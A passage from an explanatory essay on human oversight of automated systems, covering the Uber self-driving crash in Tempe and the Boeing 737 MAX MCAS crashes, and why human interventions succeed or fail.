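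Uber's engineers deliberately delayed emergency braking by one second because they worried that the car would brake violently for things that weren't there. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited for the hazard to disappear or for the driver to act, without alerting the driver that it was waiting. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent this collision, so the software sounded an alarm and began to plan a gentle slowdown.

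Removing the delay alone would not have saved Herzberg, because Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking within that limit 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have prevented the collision or greatly reduced its speed. Uber had it switch off in automated mode because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not choose between two sets of commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly before Uber's software recognised the emergency, but it would have braked much harder. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her path and hit her at less than 10 mph in the others. Volvo had an interest in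 that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a moving dummy.

### What the test driver could have done

The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road, without incident. Records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

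The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car had just come out of a bend, the street lighting was adequate, and nothing blocked the view. The board concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That conclusion is rightly tentative, since some drivers in Victor's test-track experiment crashed even though they were watching the road.

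About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later, a response time typical of drivers in experiments. The emergency alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's own collision warning, which was off, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. It might have made her look up sooner, even if she had not managed to brake in time.

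In an emergency, Uber also expected its test drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had mislabelled an object. This threshold was far too high, because a needless takeover has almost no downside for a test driver.

### What the investigators said about Uber

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of test drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency, and it traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited as factors Herzberg's crossing the road with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood and Arizona's light regulation of testing.

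Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors had video of every driver but rarely watched it, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Uber had never checked Vasquez's videos, and had given her a reward for her performance in late 2017.

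Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and added a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. The general changes, such as the second person and the extra braking system, are more reassuring than the simulation, because engineers can usually prevent a crash they already know about.

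### Who went to court

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging app on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber.

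The case is partly an example of a moral crumple zone. Of the parties the board had criticised, only the person in the driver's seat was prosecuted. Her lawyer told the judge that once Uber had sent her out alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

Elish's concept covers people who had little influence over what happened, but Vasquez could have influenced it. She had three weeks of training, had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had a clear view for several seconds. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded to the alarm in 0.2 seconds, but her job was to watch the road so that she would not depend on an alarm. It is fair to hold her responsible for not watching. The company is responsible for sending out a car with so few other safeguards against its mistakes, when it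 was predictable that some driver would stop watching.

### The 737 MAX: an override that did not last

The test driver in the Tempe crash made one late correction, while the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 corrected their aircraft more than 20 times before it crashed.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like older 737s. When a sensor on the nose indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could stop it with the thumb switches on the control column that move the stabiliser electrically, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again if the sensor reading was still high.

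Two cutout switches on the centre console could end the cycle by disconnecting the stabiliser's motor. The pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser. Boeing's checklist for a stabiliser that moves by itself already told pilots to use these switches, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

Three crews faced the fault:

| Flight | Did the crew know about MCAS? | Did they use the cutout switches? | Result |
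|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | No | Yes, after several nose-down movements | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | No | No | 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Yes | Yes, after about 35 seconds, then apparently reversed it | 157 deaths |

The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft, with the same newly fitted, badly calibrated sensor. Indonesian investigators found that on the first flight, the captain moved the switches to cutout and the trouble stopped. When he switched the motor back on, the trouble returned, so he turned the motor off again and left it off for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. This showed him that the motor was responsible, though he didn't know why it was running. An off-duty pilot was also riding in the cockpit, and Bloomberg reported in 2019 that he had diagnosed the problem for the crew.

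For about nine minutes, the control column on Flight 610 shook to warn the crew of a stall that was not happening, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and heights. The captain kept countering the nose-down movements with his thumb switches, which worked each time and may have hidden how serious the fault was. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

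After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines about the fault and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew did so quickly, but the stabiliser was already far out of position and the engines were still at take-off power. The aircraft soon exceeded its design speed limit, and the air pressed so hard on the tail that the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand. After about three minutes, they appear from the flight data to have turned the stabiliser's electric motor back on to help move it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

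Investigators disagreed about how much weight to put on the crew's actions. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American, agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Both positions can be right, because recovery was possible but required pilots to use the thumb switches to put the stabiliser back in position, then cut its motor and reduce engine power, all despite misleading alarms. A safe design should not depend on pilots doing all of this correctly. Boeing had evidence of the problem. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

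Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the US regulator let it fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose pitches up too far, so a pilot's single correction now lasts. It can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. Pilots must also practise handling the fault in a simulator.

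### Time, information, authority and practice

Set side by side, the cases suggest that a lack of formal authority was rarely the problem:

| People who might have intervened | Time available | Information | Authority | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant, Austin | No urgent deadline | Video; exact view unpublished | Their answer decided what the car did | Unpublished |
| Remote staff, Cruise | About 4 seconds | Video of the collision only | No request to answer | Little use in 4 seconds |
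| Anyone remote, Pony.ai | 2.5 seconds | None in time | Little use in 2.5 seconds | Little use in 2.5 seconds |
| Test driver, Tempe | 2 to 4 seconds, if watching | Clear view; alarm almost at impact | Full control | 3 weeks' training, 73 laps |
| Lion Air 043 crew | Minutes | False alarms; a third pilot's help | Cutout switches | General checklist |
| Lion Air 610 crew | About 9 minutes | False alarms | Cutout switches | General checklist |
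| Ethiopian 302 crew | About 4 minutes | False alarms; written warning about MCAS | Cutout switches; wheel too stiff at speed | No simulator practice of this fault |

Lack of time was decisive in only two of the cases, Cruise and Pony.ai. Nobody outside either car could have helped, however skilled or well informed, and a rule giving remote staff more power would not change that. Both cars needed better default behavior beforehand.

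When people had time to intervene, they failed mainly because they lacked information. The two Lion Air flights are the closest of these cases to a controlled comparison, because the aircraft, the fault and the switches were the same. The crew that survived identified the malfunctioning part. However, these are only two flights, and the crews differed in other ways, including skill and luck.

The Ethiopian crew knew about the fault and chose the right switches, but they lacked practice in carrying out the steps in the right order while the aircraft accelerated. Bainbridge's advice to spend the most on training for the systems that least often need human intervention applies here, because an airline pilot could easily finish a career without seeing a stabiliser run away.

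Austin is unusual because the assistant had more influence than the situation justified. A one-word answer determined whether a car could pass children getting on a bus. More time or training might have helped, but so would a rule that a single "No" can't release a car that is waiting for good reason.

### The interventions nobody investigates

Investigations start from harm or a near miss, so their cases cannot be used to estimate how often people intervene successfully. When a remote assistant correctly answers "Yes" to the school-bus question, for example, the car stays stopped, as it should, and no one writes a report. In April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed investigations, Tempe and a shuttle in Las Vegas, and two open ones.

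Investigators see only the violations, so they cannot calculate an error rate from these cases. If remote assistants answered 100,000 questions about school buses a year and got 20 wrong, investigators would see the same 20 violations as if the assistants had answered only 100, although the error rate would be 0.02% rather than 20%. Waymo knows how many of these questions its cars send but has not disclosed the number.

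Even company records can omit successful interventions. Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In one, an oncoming car was in the Uber's lane, and the test driver steered away and hit a parked car. This counts as a crash, although it may have been the best result available. If she had steered into an empty space, it would not be on the list.

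The Lion Air crew's successful intervention nearly went unrecorded in the same way. After landing in Jakarta, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments, but not that the control column had shaken throughout the flight or that he had needed the cutout switches. Engineers worked on the faults he had listed and cleared the aircraft to fly. Investigators reconstructed his actions only because the next crew, who had no way of knowing about them, crashed the following morning.
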